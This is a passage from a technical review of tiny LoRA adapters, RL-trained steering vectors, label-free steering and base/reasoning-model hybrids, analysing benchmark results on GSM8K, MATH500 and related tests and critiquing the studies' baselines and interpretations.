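|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 66% |
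| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 196 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 196 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 100,352 | 80% |

The gap is 14.9 points for the first model and 22.3 for the second. The mathematics model appears to need hundreds of times as many parameters to recover a similar share of its gap. Earlier training could explain the difference. The Instruct model had already been through reinforcement learning, including preference training on mathematics, so it might need only a small adjustment, while the mathematics model still had more to learn.

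The mismatched baseline is a simpler explanation. In the tests by Kulkarni and colleagues, the untrained Instruct model averages 51.4% over the same six benchmarks with greedy decoding and 48.4% with sampling. Measured from the base model's 40.3%, it would appear to recover about 74% of the gap with greedy decoding or 54% with sampling. The 66% for 13 parameters falls between these figures, so an adapter that did nothing could have produced it. The 196-parameter adapter would still be about 2 points ahead of the greedy average.

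This estimate is rough because the two studies used different prompts and graders, and Kulkarni and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens. One could check it directly by running the Instruct model in Morris and colleagues' software with all the adapter's parameters set to zero.

### An independent test

Kulkarni and colleagues trained adapters on ten models from four families and measured each model's score before training themselves. They did not replicate the 13-parameter experiment exactly. All matrices share one vector v, and they trained the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on the harder MATH problems instead of GSM8K.

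Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had almost nothing to gain from training. Using GRPO to train up to 16 parameters raised its GSM8K score by at most 0.4 points, and even an ordinary rank-32 LoRA adapter added only 2.9 points on MATH500. The model was already so consistent on the training questions that in 73% of its groups of four answers, all four received the same reward, which provides no training signal.

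The base models improved much more. The table shows gains in percentage points on MATH500, with scores averaged over four sampled answers per question.

| Starting model | TinyLoRA, 4 parameters | TinyLoRA, 256 parameters | LoRA, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 6.9 | 16.9 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8.5 | 21.7 | 30.4 |

The rank-32 adapter has about 81 million parameters. An adapter with 256 parameters recovered 59% of its gain in the general model and 71% in the mathematics model. The mathematics model therefore responded to a tiny adapter at least as well as the general model did, unlike in Morris and colleagues' results.

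Most of the gain on GSM8K disappears with greedy decoding. After training on MATH with 16 parameters, the Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 14.8 points higher on GSM8K with sampling but only 0.7 points higher with greedy decoding. Without the adapter, the model scored 23 points lower with sampling than with greedy decoding. The adapter recovered almost two-thirds of that loss, so it mainly made the model more likely to sample the answers it already gave with greedy decoding. On MATH500, the same training added 14.8 points with sampling and 4.6 with greedy decoding, which suggests some improvement beyond this effect.

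An adapter with two parameters raised the greedy GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 41.5% to almost 69%, one of the largest gains. Without the adapter, the model's greedy answers often ended in a repetition loop, and Kulkarni and colleagues attribute part of the gain to stopping the loop.

They found this adapter with *Bayesian optimization*, which is practical only when there are few parameters to adjust. The search tests a setting of v on 256 training questions and counts the correct answers. It then uses a statistical model to estimate the success rate of untried settings and select the next one to test. For Qwen2.5-7B, the search gained 5.8, 7.1 and 10.3 points on MATH500 with one, two and four parameters, compared with 4.8, 2.2 and 6.9 for GRPO. GRPO can therefore miss good settings even with only a few parameters to learn, so a poor GRPO result does not prove that an adapter is too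 small. With 64 or more parameters, the search did worse than GRPO.

### Larger models need fewer parameters

Morris and colleagues report that larger Qwen2.5-Instruct models need fewer trainable parameters to reach 95% of the performance of full fine-tuning. The smallest updates improved only the larger models. The researchers suggest that a handful of parameters could be enough to train trillion-parameter models for many tasks, though such models are far larger than any they tested.

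A model that starts with a high score can reach a 95% threshold more easily. If the threshold means 95% of the final score, as the wording suggests, a model could reach it without learning anything. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives GSM8K scores before further training of 73.2%, 86.7%, 91.6% and 94.8% for the 1.5-, 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter Instruct models. The 14-billion-parameter model is already above 95% of almost any score that training could achieve. The lower baselines in Morris and colleagues' set-up would weaken this effect, but not necessarily remove it.

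Kulkarni and colleagues also found larger gains in larger models, using a comparison that does not rely on a threshold. With 16 parameters and training on MATH, the sampled MATH500 score rose from 43.5% to 58.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 8.9% to 10.0% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. For the mathematics versions of these models, the gain was 14.5 points at 7 billion parameters and 9.0 at 1.5 billion. The smaller models also started with fewer correct answers to learn from, so size may not be the only cause.

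### Weaker results for Llama

In Morris and colleagues' experiments, Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trainable parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters, but reached 85% on GSM8K with 500. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B at 84.5% without further training. Morris and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or pre-training may explain the gap between Qwen and Llama. For example, Qwen may have seen similar problems during pre-training.

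Other model families also gain little. In tests by Kulkarni and colleagues, training up to four parameters with GRPO improved the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B by at most 1.9 points. These models solved only 1% to 3% of the training problems, compared with 42% for Qwen2.5-7B, and at least 90% of their groups of answers gave GRPO no training signal.

Easier training questions might have helped. Zeng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning fails unless the difficulty of the questions suits the model. With suitable questions and full fine-tuning, they raised the GSM8K score of the Llama 3.1 8B base model from 39.7% to 79.2%. These results do not show how much of this gain a tiny adapter could achieve.

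Bayesian optimization, which needs no gradient, also produced little improvement in the three models. This suggests that the adapter's few random directions contained few changes that would help them, at least on difficult problems.

### How to spend a small number of parameters

Morris and colleagues tested several design choices, mostly on 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models:

- **Frozen rank.** Raising r from 1 to 2 helped a little, but higher values lowered accuracy. They suspect that the extra frozen directions make the short vector harder to train.
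- **Sharing.** For a given number of parameters, it was better to give each matrix one number of its own than to share several numbers among many matrices.
- **Grouping.** Sharing between matrices at a similar depth worked better than sharing between matrices of the same type, such as those that compute attention queries.
- **Precision.** Storing the parameters as 32-bit numbers gave better results than 16-bit formats, even for the same total number of bytes.

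Grouping matrices by type to share a vector brings no benefit, which is slightly surprising because matrices of the same type have the same function in each layer. The reason may be that each matrix multiplies the shared vector v by its own random P, so the same value of v has unrelated effects on any two matrices.

Krishnamachari's *TinyLoRA Public Research Pack* makes further tests easier by providing public code, including a 13-parameter configuration for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But the code uses a simplified form of GRPO that doesn't limit how far the output probabilities can change, so failing to reproduce the original result with it would not be strong evidence against that result.

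### Uses beyond mathematics

Morris and colleagues trained only on mathematics and caution that their results may not extend to fields such as science or creative writing. Later work applies TinyLoRA to other problems.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses it to guarantee how well a model will do on new questions. A model with few trainable parameters has little room to memorize its training questions, so its training score is a better guide to its score on new ones. The paper uses PAC-Bayes bounds, but a simpler formula shows the principle. With probability at least 1 − δ,

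accuracy on new questions ≥ training accuracy − √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where b is the number of bits that training can set and n is the number of training questions. Thirteen bfloat16 parameters contain 208 bits, and GSM8K has 7,473 training questions. At 95% confidence, the score on new questions of the same kind would be at most about 10 points lower than the training score. For a rank-1 LoRA adapter with 3 million parameters, the formula allows a drop of more than 4,000 points, so it guarantees nothing. The formula does not protect against questions that the original model saw during pre-training.

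*BoostLoRA* combines many tiny adapters. In each round, it finds the training examples that the model gets wrong, trains a new 12-parameter adapter on them and adds the result to the weights. The total number of trained parameters grows with each round, and the combined update can reach a higher rank than any single adapter. The paper applies the method to language models and to ESM2-650M, a model of protein sequences.

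*Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies adapters with a handful to a few hundred parameters to a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot. The adapters are meant to change how high the robot holds an object while carrying it. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had already taught the model to do the tasks, so the adapters adjust the style of an existing skill.

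## Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning

LoRA and TinyLoRA change a model's weights, but Sinii and colleagues kept every weight fixed and trained only vectors that the model adds to its residual stream. Their "steering vector" is a set of vectors, one added at the end of each layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the set has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 trainable numbers, about 0.0016% of the model's parameters.

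### Training and results

All the vectors start at zero. For each question, the model writes several answers. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it gives the correct result in box notation and 0 otherwise. The algorithm, RLOO, compares each reward with the group's average, as GRPO does, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

The model adds the same vector s at every token, so the gradient for s is a sum over tokens:

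∂J/∂s = Σₜ ∂J/∂hₜ

where J is the training objective and hₜ is the stream at token t. A shift that would help at some tokens and do equal harm at others cancels out in this sum. Training can therefore only find shifts that are useful on balance over whole answers.

The table shows accuracy when the training and test problems come from the same collection, averaged over eight answers to each of 500 test problems.

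| Starting model | Test | Before training | Full fine-tuning | Steering vectors | Rank-4 LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | GSM8K | 1.1% | 76.5% | 70.4% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 86.5% | 79.9% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6% | 78.9% | 73.8% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH | 32.5% | 52.4% | 50.8% | 50.4% |
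| Llama 3.1 8B base | MATH | 0.8% | 27.4% | 22.1% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7% | 70.4% | 65.3% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5% | 44.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% |

Two of the models score near zero before training, largely because of the required answer format, so the differences between methods are more informative than the gains. On GSM8K, steering matched full fine-tuning in the instruction-tuned Llama model and scored 5 to 7 points lower in the other three. On MATH, it scored 6.9 points higher than full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.6 to 5.3 points lower in the other models.

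Sinii and colleagues also tested each trained model on the other collection. After training on GSM8K, steering beat full fine-tuning on MATH in three of the four models, by up to 7.9 points. They suggest that adjusting so few numbers acts as regularization, limiting overfitting. But the full fine-tuning runs may also have fallen short of what the method can do. Steering vectors trained on the easier GSM8K problems brought Qwen2.5-1.5B to 48.7% on MATH, while full fine-tuning on MATH itself reached 44.5%. They acknowledge that they tested a narrow range of training settings.

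Over all sixteen combinations of model, training set and test set, steering was ahead in five, level in one and behind in ten.

### Why an adapter can do better

In nine of the ten cases where steering fell behind full fine-tuning, rank-4 LoRA came closer to matching it. LoRA closed the gap completely in only two, so the paper's claim that it always bridges the gap is too strong.

Sinii and colleagues attribute LoRA's advantage to finer control over what it adds to the residual stream. For example, a shift of +1 along some direction might help while the model is calculating, and a shift of −1 might help when it should stop and give the answer. A fixed vector has to apply the same shift in both cases, and the best compromise may be close to zero. A rank-1 adapter adds b(a · x), so it can produce both shifts if a · x is positive at tokens where the model is calculating and negative at tokens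 where it should answer.

However, the LoRA adapters probably also had many more trainable parameters than the steering vectors. A rank-4 adapter on every large matrix of Llama 3.1 8B would have over 10 million. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of an update that depends on the input from the benefit of having more parameters.

### Larger models and a changed claim

The version presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025 covers more models and harder tests. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained all the models on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems. Their poster for the conference paper, *Think small*, gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

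| Starting model | Before training | Full fine-tuning | Steering vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3% | 22.7% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 37.1% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1% | 41.3% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1% | 33.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8% | 43.5% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 3.9% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.7% | 26.1% | 26.1% |

Steering came within a point of full fine-tuning or beat it in every model except the Llama base model, where it recovered 68% of full fine-tuning's gain. It was also much more efficient to train. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, sending the updated parameters between GPUs took 22 seconds in total, compared with 28 minutes for full fine-tuning.

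Sinii and colleagues also changed their conclusion. In May 2025, they argued that their results support the view that the base model already has the reasoning skills. Their November abstract omits this and presents the result as an upper limit on how many trainable parameters reasoning requires. The scores support this upper limit without any assumption about what a vector does inside the model.

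### One vector at one layer

When all the vectors train together, each can depend on the others, which makes it hard to tell what any one does. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a vector at only one layer, and repeated this for each layer. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 27, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The results below are for the Qwen model, with sampling rather than greedy decoding.

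| What training adjusts | Average over six tests | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3% | 0% |
| Vector at layer 27 (last) | 29.4% | 51% |
| Vector at layer 0 (first) | 35.1% | 71% |
| Vector at layer 26 (next to last) | 36.9% | 77% |
| Vector at layer 16 | 40.1% | 87% |
| Vectors at all 28 layers | 42.9% | 97% |
| All weights | 43.8% | 100% |

In the Qwen model, a single vector of 3,584 trained numbers recovered up to 87% of the gap. Vectors at layers 23 and 24 were exceptions, recovering only about 21%, which the researchers trace to the normalization step at the start of layer 25. In the Llama model, a vector at layer 9 recovered 88%.

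These percentages depend heavily on sampling. With greedy decoding, the untrained Qwen model scores 24.8%, which is 36% of the way from its sampled score to the fully trained model's score. Greedy decoding raises the untrained Llama model's score from 11.7% to 21.5%, two-thirds of the way to the 26.4% that full training reaches. Part of the gain from training therefore comes from making the model pick its likelier tokens more consistently. With greedy decoding, several single-layer vectors matched the full set. Sinii and colleagues suggest that these vectors act on the right mechanisms but can't concentrate the model's probabilities enough on their own.

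### The last layer favours certain first words

The last layer's vector is the easiest to understand, because the model only has to turn the residual stream into token probabilities after it. To do so, it takes the dot product of the stream with a vector u for each token in its vocabulary. Leaving aside a normalization step, steering with s changes the probability p of a token to

p' = p · e^(u · s) / Z

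where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each token therefore has a fixed multiplier, whatever the question. If the multiplier for one token is 7.4 and 1 for all others, a probability of 10% rises to 45%, but a probability of 0.01% rises to only 0.07%. The same vector can have a large effect at one position and almost none at the next.

To find the favoured tokens, Sinii and colleagues compared s with every u, a technique called the *logit lens*. The best match in the Qwen model was "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. Two random vectors with 3,584 entries typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. On 1,000 training questions, the vector raised the probability of "To" far more than that of any other token, and this increase occurred almost entirely at the start of the answer.

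They then removed the vector and added "To", the first word of many worked solutions, to the end of each prompt, so that the untrained model had to continue from there. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. With sampling, this was more than a third of the gain from full fine-tuning.

In Llama the corresponding word was "Step", but the match was weaker and the gain smaller. With greedy decoding, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the trained vector. The researchers think this is because the vector also affects later tokens, where it may do harm. An input-dependent adapter would avoid this limitation. Vectors trained on another dataset, open-s1, favoured the same two words.

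### The next-to-last layer works through the MLP

A vector at layer 26 passes through one more layer before the output. That layer computes

Y = X + attention(X), then Z = Y + MLP(Y)

where X is the incoming stream. With a technique known as *path patching*, Sinii and colleagues added the trained vector at different points in this computation to see which parts of the layer its effect depends on.

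Adding the vector to Z, so that it skips the whole layer, reduced the gain to about that of the last-layer vector. Adding it to Y, so that it skips only the attention part, preserved over half of the gain. Feeding the vector into the value projection of a single attention head restored most of the rest.

This doesn't mean that the vector changes which tokens the head attends to. An attention head outputs a weighted average of the values at earlier tokens, with weights αⱼ that add up to 1. If every value shifts by the same amount c, the output shifts by exactly c:

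Σⱼ αⱼ(vⱼ + c) = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ + c

So the head only turns the steering vector into another fixed vector and passes it to the MLP. If attention does nothing else, a vector trained directly at Y should work equally well. Such a vector scored 38.8%, compared with 36.9% for the one at layer 26.

The effect goes beyond the first word. In the researchers' examples, the vector at Y makes "calculations" more likely in place of "solution", and encourages line breaks and Python comment markers in the middle of a sentence. The researchers suggest that this may keep the model from ending its working too early, but they tested the effect on accuracy only for "To", not for these words.

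In Llama, about 70% of the gain remained without the attention part, and no single head accounted for the rest. A vector trained after the attention part again matched the ordinary next-to-last-layer vector.

### Middle layers remain harder to explain

The most effective single vectors are in the middle of the model, where the logit lens is less reliable than at the last layer. In their first paper, Sinii and colleagues applied the logit lens to vectors from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and asked OpenAI's o3 model to group the 50 closest tokens at each layer. The layer 2 vector matched programming terms and people's names, the layer 17 vector matched words such as "correctness" and "derive", and the layer 30 vector matched connectives such as "because" and "therefore". From the layer 17 words, they inferred that the model checks its steps there. This interpretation is speculative because the logit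 lens skips all the later layers and o3 chose the themes. Sinii and colleagues also warn that later computations can change the signal.

The follow-up tested the hypothesis that a vector added at an early layer reaches a later layer as roughly the vector that training would have found there. Sinii and colleagues ran the model with and without each vector and recorded how the residual stream changed at every later layer. One layer on, the change had nearly the same direction at every token. At later layers the direction varied more between tokens, but its cosine similarity to the average change stayed above 0.3. The change was almost perpendicular to the vectors trained at those later layers, which counts against the hypothesis.

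Perpendicular vectors can still have the same effect on behaviour. To check this, the researchers trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the original ones, and these did worse. They conclude that different layers rely on different mechanisms. At the output, however, the average changes from all layers but the last were similar, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75, so the vectors may produce a similar overall effect through different mechanisms. How they do so is still unknown, and the researchers name the middle layers as a subject for future work.

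### Moving vectors between related models

Sinii and colleagues also transferred full sets of vectors between models of the same family and size. The table shows the gain from the transferred vectors as a percentage of the gain the receiving model got from its own vectors.

| Vectors trained on → used in | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → Instruct | 94% | 55% | 74% |
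| Instruct → base | 38% | 36% | 28% |
| Base → Math | 36% | 32% | – |
| Math → base | 32% | 74% | – |
| Instruct → Math | 21% | 5% | – |
| Math → Instruct | 31% | −34% | – |

Most transfers helped, so vectors that raise scores in one model keep some of their effect after further training. Vectors transferred much better from a base model to its instruction-tuned version than in the other direction. This may be because the base model needs help that instruction tuning already provides, which vectors trained on the instruction-tuned model would therefore lack.

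The percentages can exaggerate differences when the receiving model gained little from its own vectors. That may be the case for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Kulkarni and colleagues found had almost nothing to gain from training. Vectors could also transfer without carrying reasoning skills, for example by carrying a preference for starting with "To".

### Training without correct answers

In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) trained the same kind of vectors without labels showing which answers were right. They added a vector to the output of each MLP, which is equivalent to adding it at the end of the layer. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this gives 28 × 3,584 = 100,352 trainable numbers.

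For each question, the model writes 32 to 64 answers, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label. Answers that match the label get a reward of +1, all others get −1, and GRPO uses these rewards to update the vectors. Training runs for 200 steps on the test questions, without the correct answers. The idea comes from an earlier method, test-time reinforcement learning, which usually trains all the weights.

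The table compares the vectors with majority voting without any training, and with other ways of training on the same rewards. The matched LoRA adapter has the same number of trainable parameters as the vectors. AI2D, LogicVista and MathVista test reasoning about images, and MMAU tests audio understanding.

| Model and test | Untrained | Majority vote | Matched LoRA | Rank-64 LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Steering vectors |
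|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 45.9% | 73.4% | 69.3% | 75.6% | 77.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 56.0% | 65.5% | 78.8% | 75.7% | 83.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AI2D | 73.6% | 76.0% | 75.3% | 79.2% | 80.2% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LogicVista | 37.5% | 40.9% | 35.9% | 40.7% | 46.1% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MathVista | 61.6% | 64.7% | 63.8% | 63.2% | 62.6% | 65.4% |
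| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, MMAU | 57.4% | 60.5% | 58.1% | 59.6% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

On MATH500, the vectors raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 30.8 points, while voting over many attempts without them raised it by 27.5. Training mostly taught this model to give in one attempt the answer it would otherwise reach by voting. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vectors added 23.5 points and voting alone added only 9.5.

The gains also held on 4,500 other problems from MATH, where the trained vectors raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 46.3% to 70.9% and the mathematics model's from 52.5% to 75.4%.

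#### How informative the controls are

The vectors beat the matched LoRA adapter on all six tests. Vakada and colleagues take this as evidence that the choice of trainable directions matters more than their number. But to match the vectors' size, they put rank-1 adapters only on the attention query matrices of 14 layers, and Thinking Machines Lab had found that adapters on attention matrices do worse than those on MLP matrices. A matched adapter on the MLP matrices of a few layers would be a fairer comparison.

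Vakada and colleagues also trained an input-dependent change to the residual stream, again with 100,352 parameters. With this change, Qwen2.5-7B reached 73.9% at its best point in training but finished at 67.0%, with a standard deviation of almost 13 points between runs. They used the learning rate chosen for the steering vectors, which may not have suited this method. Even so, the result shows that letting the change depend on the input can make training less stable.

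Another experiment gave some of the runs the correct answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, steering scored 75.5% with them and 76.7% without, so the lack of labels did not hurt steering at this size. Full fine-tuning rose from 77.0% to 87.9% with correct answers. However, those runs trained on the answers to the same 500 questions used to test them, and a model with 7.6 billion trainable weights has more than enough capacity to memorize those answers.

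To explain why some vectors train better than others, the researchers measured how much of the full gradient g lies in the directions that training can use. If P projects g onto those directions, a sufficiently small step of size η improves the objective by at least

(η/2) · ‖Pg‖²

They computed ‖Pg‖² for single vectors at nine different layers and then trained each vector. The ranking by ‖Pg‖² closely matched the ranking by final accuracy (Spearman correlation 0.92). Nine layers are a small sample, and the bound covers only a single small step, but the measurement could help to choose a layer before training.

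#### When the majority is wrong

A majority vote is a good label only if the correct answer is the model's most common one. Vakada and colleagues bound the chance of a wrong label by

(K − 1) · e^(−GΔ²/2)

where K is the number of possible answers, G is the number of votes, and Δ is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most common wrong one. With two possible answers, 64 votes and a Δ of 0.3, the bound is about 6%. If Δ is negative, more votes make a wrong label more certain, and training then reinforces the mistake.

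The researchers found such a case in MathVista. On all 49 questions about the age difference between two people in a photo, the trained model answered 0, which was correct for one of them. The untrained model got none right, but mostly said it could not tell. In the audio test, one type of question, about counting words with certain sounds, made up 15% of the questions but accounted for two-thirds of the improvement. The model's written reasoning on these questions did not support its answers. On the other audio questions, accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, which Vakada and colleagues consider too little to count as an improvement.

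Some of the gain on AI2D came from the grading program being able to read more of the answers. No such single cause was found for the gain on LogicVista, where steering corrected 77 answers and made 47 correct ones wrong.

#### Different vectors, similar improvements

Vakada and colleagues also followed Sinii and colleagues in training vectors for Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct answers on DeepScaleR, and compared these vectors with their own. The two sets had a cosine similarity of only 0.17 overall, and slightly below zero at the last layer, yet they helped the model solve many of the same problems. Of the 266 MATH500 problems that the untrained model got wrong, it solved 155 with the first set and 146 with the second. The two groups had 129 problems in common, compared with about 85 expected by chance.

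Part of this overlap must come from differences in problem difficulty, because any improvement is likely to fix the easier problems first. The overlap still fits the idea that both sets of vectors help the model with problems it was already close to solving.

### Can a fixed vector only amplify?

The argument that these experiments reveal existing skills depends on the assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has. This is somewhat plausible, because the vectors are the same for every question and so can't contain the steps of any particular solution. The frozen weights have to do all the computation that depends on the question.

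The assumption holds almost by definition at the last layer, because the vector only multiplies token probabilities by fixed factors. But a vector there recovered only 51% of the gap in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vectors that recovered more act at earlier layers, and later layers process them nonlinearly.

A simplified MLP neuron shows why this matters. Suppose that it takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and outputs

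max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2)

The output is 0 for every combination of inputs, so the neuron contributes nothing. If a steering vector raises the sum by 1, the neuron computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

With the steering vector added, the neuron outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, which means it detects whether two things are true together. It carried no such signal before, so steering did not strengthen an existing one. However, the weights that combine the two inputs were already there, so one could also say that the vector activated an unused ability.

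Whether a steering vector creates features or amplifies existing ones depends on the definition of a feature. If any computation that some fixed shift in activations can switch on counts as already present, the assumption that steering only amplifies existing features is true by definition, and successful steering is no evidence for it. If a feature has to be active in the unsteered model, the assumption can be false, and the steered model's accuracy can't show whether it is.

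Sinii and colleagues' interpretation of their scores has a related weakness. They take a match between steering and full fine-tuning as evidence that training draws on skills the model already has, but they attribute a shortfall to the coarse control that a fixed vector provides, so neither outcome would have counted against their assumption.

A better test would use a skill that the model is known to lack. One could train a small transformer on arithmetic problems that never require a certain operation, then train steering vectors on problems that do. Supervised training would suit this test better than reinforcement learning, which gets no signal from problems the model always fails. If the vectors taught the model the missing operation, success with steering alone would not prove that a model already had a skill. If the vectors failed while full fine-tuning succeeded, that would be good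 evidence that steering relies on existing skills, at least for that model and task.

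## Steering a base model with directions chosen by a reasoning model

The vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained by reward act at every token, and it is hard to say what most of them do. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) steered a base model with a small set of vectors applied only occasionally. Each vector is meant to produce one recognizable kind of reasoning step, such as a calculation or a restatement of the question. A reasoning model runs alongside the base model and determines which vector to apply and at which tokens.

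Venhoff and colleagues argue that if this combination scores nearly as well as the reasoning model, the base model could already carry out the steps, and training mainly taught it when to use them.

### Sorting sentences into kinds of step

The method needs a list of the kinds of step that a reasoning model takes. Instead of writing one by hand, the researchers derived it from the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Ward, Riechers and Shai used on their rank-1 adapter:

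1. The reasoning model answers questions from MMLU-Pro. In the first version of the paper, from October 2025, 12,102 questions produced about 430,000 sentences of reasoning.
2. For each sentence, average the residual stream over its tokens to get one vector, x.
3. Train the autoencoder to rebuild x from a few learned patterns. It computes z = TopK(W(x − b)), where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The first version used k = 3.
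4. For each entry of z, a language model reads sentences with a strong response and writes a title and a description.

With only 5 to 50 patterns, the autoencoder has to group sentences by their broadest differences. The researchers scored each version on how reliably a language model could sort sentences using the category descriptions, how well the sentences fitted their categories, and how distinct the categories were. The scores levelled off at around 10 to 20 categories, and the final lists have 5 to 15.

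The categories are fairly stable. When the researchers retrained one autoencoder with five random seeds, 93% of the categories in any run had a close counterpart in any other. But some stable categories may not be ways of reasoning. One of the smallest model's ten categories, "Legal Findings and Conclusions", seems to reflect the subject of some MMLU-Pro questions.

### Training a vector for each category

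The vectors come from a second round of training, which leaves the base model's weights fixed:

1. The reasoning model writes answers to 9,794 questions, about half of them from MATH and the rest mostly from science and general reasoning.
2. The base model reads these answers. At each token, the researchers check whether its most probable next token is the one that the reasoning model actually wrote. They call every mismatch a *disagreement*.
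3. The autoencoder assigns each disagreement to a category, based on the reasoning model's activations at that token.
4. Training adjusts one vector per category, together with a small network that sets its strength, to make the reasoning model's next token more probable at the disagreements.

At a token where the base model's residual stream is h and the category is c, the addition is

α(h, c) · v_c

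where v_c is the category's vector and α, which cannot be negative, is its strength. The strength depends on h, so the addition has more in common with a rank-1 adapter than with a fixed steering vector. The network that computes α is also much larger than the vectors. For Qwen2.5-7B, 15 vectors of 3,584 entries come to 53,760 trainable numbers, while the first layer of the network has about 1.8 million.

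Venhoff and colleagues trained three sets of vectors for each pair of models and kept the set that recovered the largest share of the gap on 788 held-out questions. None of these questions came from the final tests, so the selection shouldn't bias the test scores, but those scores describe the best of three runs rather than a typical one.

### How the hybrid writes an answer

The resulting *hybrid model* repeats the following steps for every token:

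1. Both models read the answer so far, and each predicts the next token.
2. If the predictions match, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they differ, the autoencoder finds the strongest category in the reasoning model's activations.
4. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's residual stream, about 37% of the way through its layers, and continues with the steered base model's prediction.

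The autoencoder was trained on averages over whole sentences, but here it classifies single tokens, which may make its classifications less reliable.

The base model gets a bare question-and-answer prompt, with or without steering, while the reasoning models get the instructions their developers recommend, so some of the gap between them may come from the prompt and the answer format.

### Results for nine pairs of models

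The researchers tested nine pairs. Four of the reasoning models come from *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), a project that applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5 base models. Four more are distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The ninth, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, went through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning and then reinforcement learning. The last column of the table gives the most frequent category on MATH500 and its share of the steered tokens.

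| Base model | Reasoning model | Tokens steered, GSM8K | Tokens steered, MATH500 | Most frequent category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 7.1% | 5.9% | Algebraic manipulation (36%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 8.8% | 4.9% | Substitution and computation (19%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 6.9% | 5.9% | Stepwise analysis (29%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 11.5% | 12.2% | Performing calculations (37%) |
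| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1 distilled | 15.8% | 12.0% | Metacognitive self-prompts (23%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1 distilled | 17.6% | 12.5% | Restating the question (23%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1 distilled | 15.0% | 12.9% | Problem restatement (82%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1 distilled | 23.3% | 23.4% | Evaluating expressions (41%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 28.6% | 22.7% | Arithmetic computation (27%) |

On GSM8K, MATH500 and 1,000 other MATH problems, the four pairs trained purely by reinforcement learning recovered about 76% of the gap on average. The two smallest distilled pairs recovered almost nothing, and the two larger ones recovered about 15% to 20%. The abstract gives an average of 11% for supervised fine-tuning, which includes QwQ at about 20%. The four distilled pairs alone average 8.5%.

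The 76% is an average over tests with very different results. With the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero models, the hybrid recovered 88% to 94% of the gap on GSM8K but only 49% to 60% on the two sets of MATH problems. The vectors were trained on MATH questions and not on GSM8K, so familiarity with the questions can't explain the difference. For the overall average to reach 76%, the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter pairs must have averaged between 80% and 90%. The weakest reasoning models therefore raise the average considerably. The Open-Reasoner-Zero developers report MATH500 scores of 31.0% and 58.0% for these two models, compared with 81.4% and 92.2% for the larger two.

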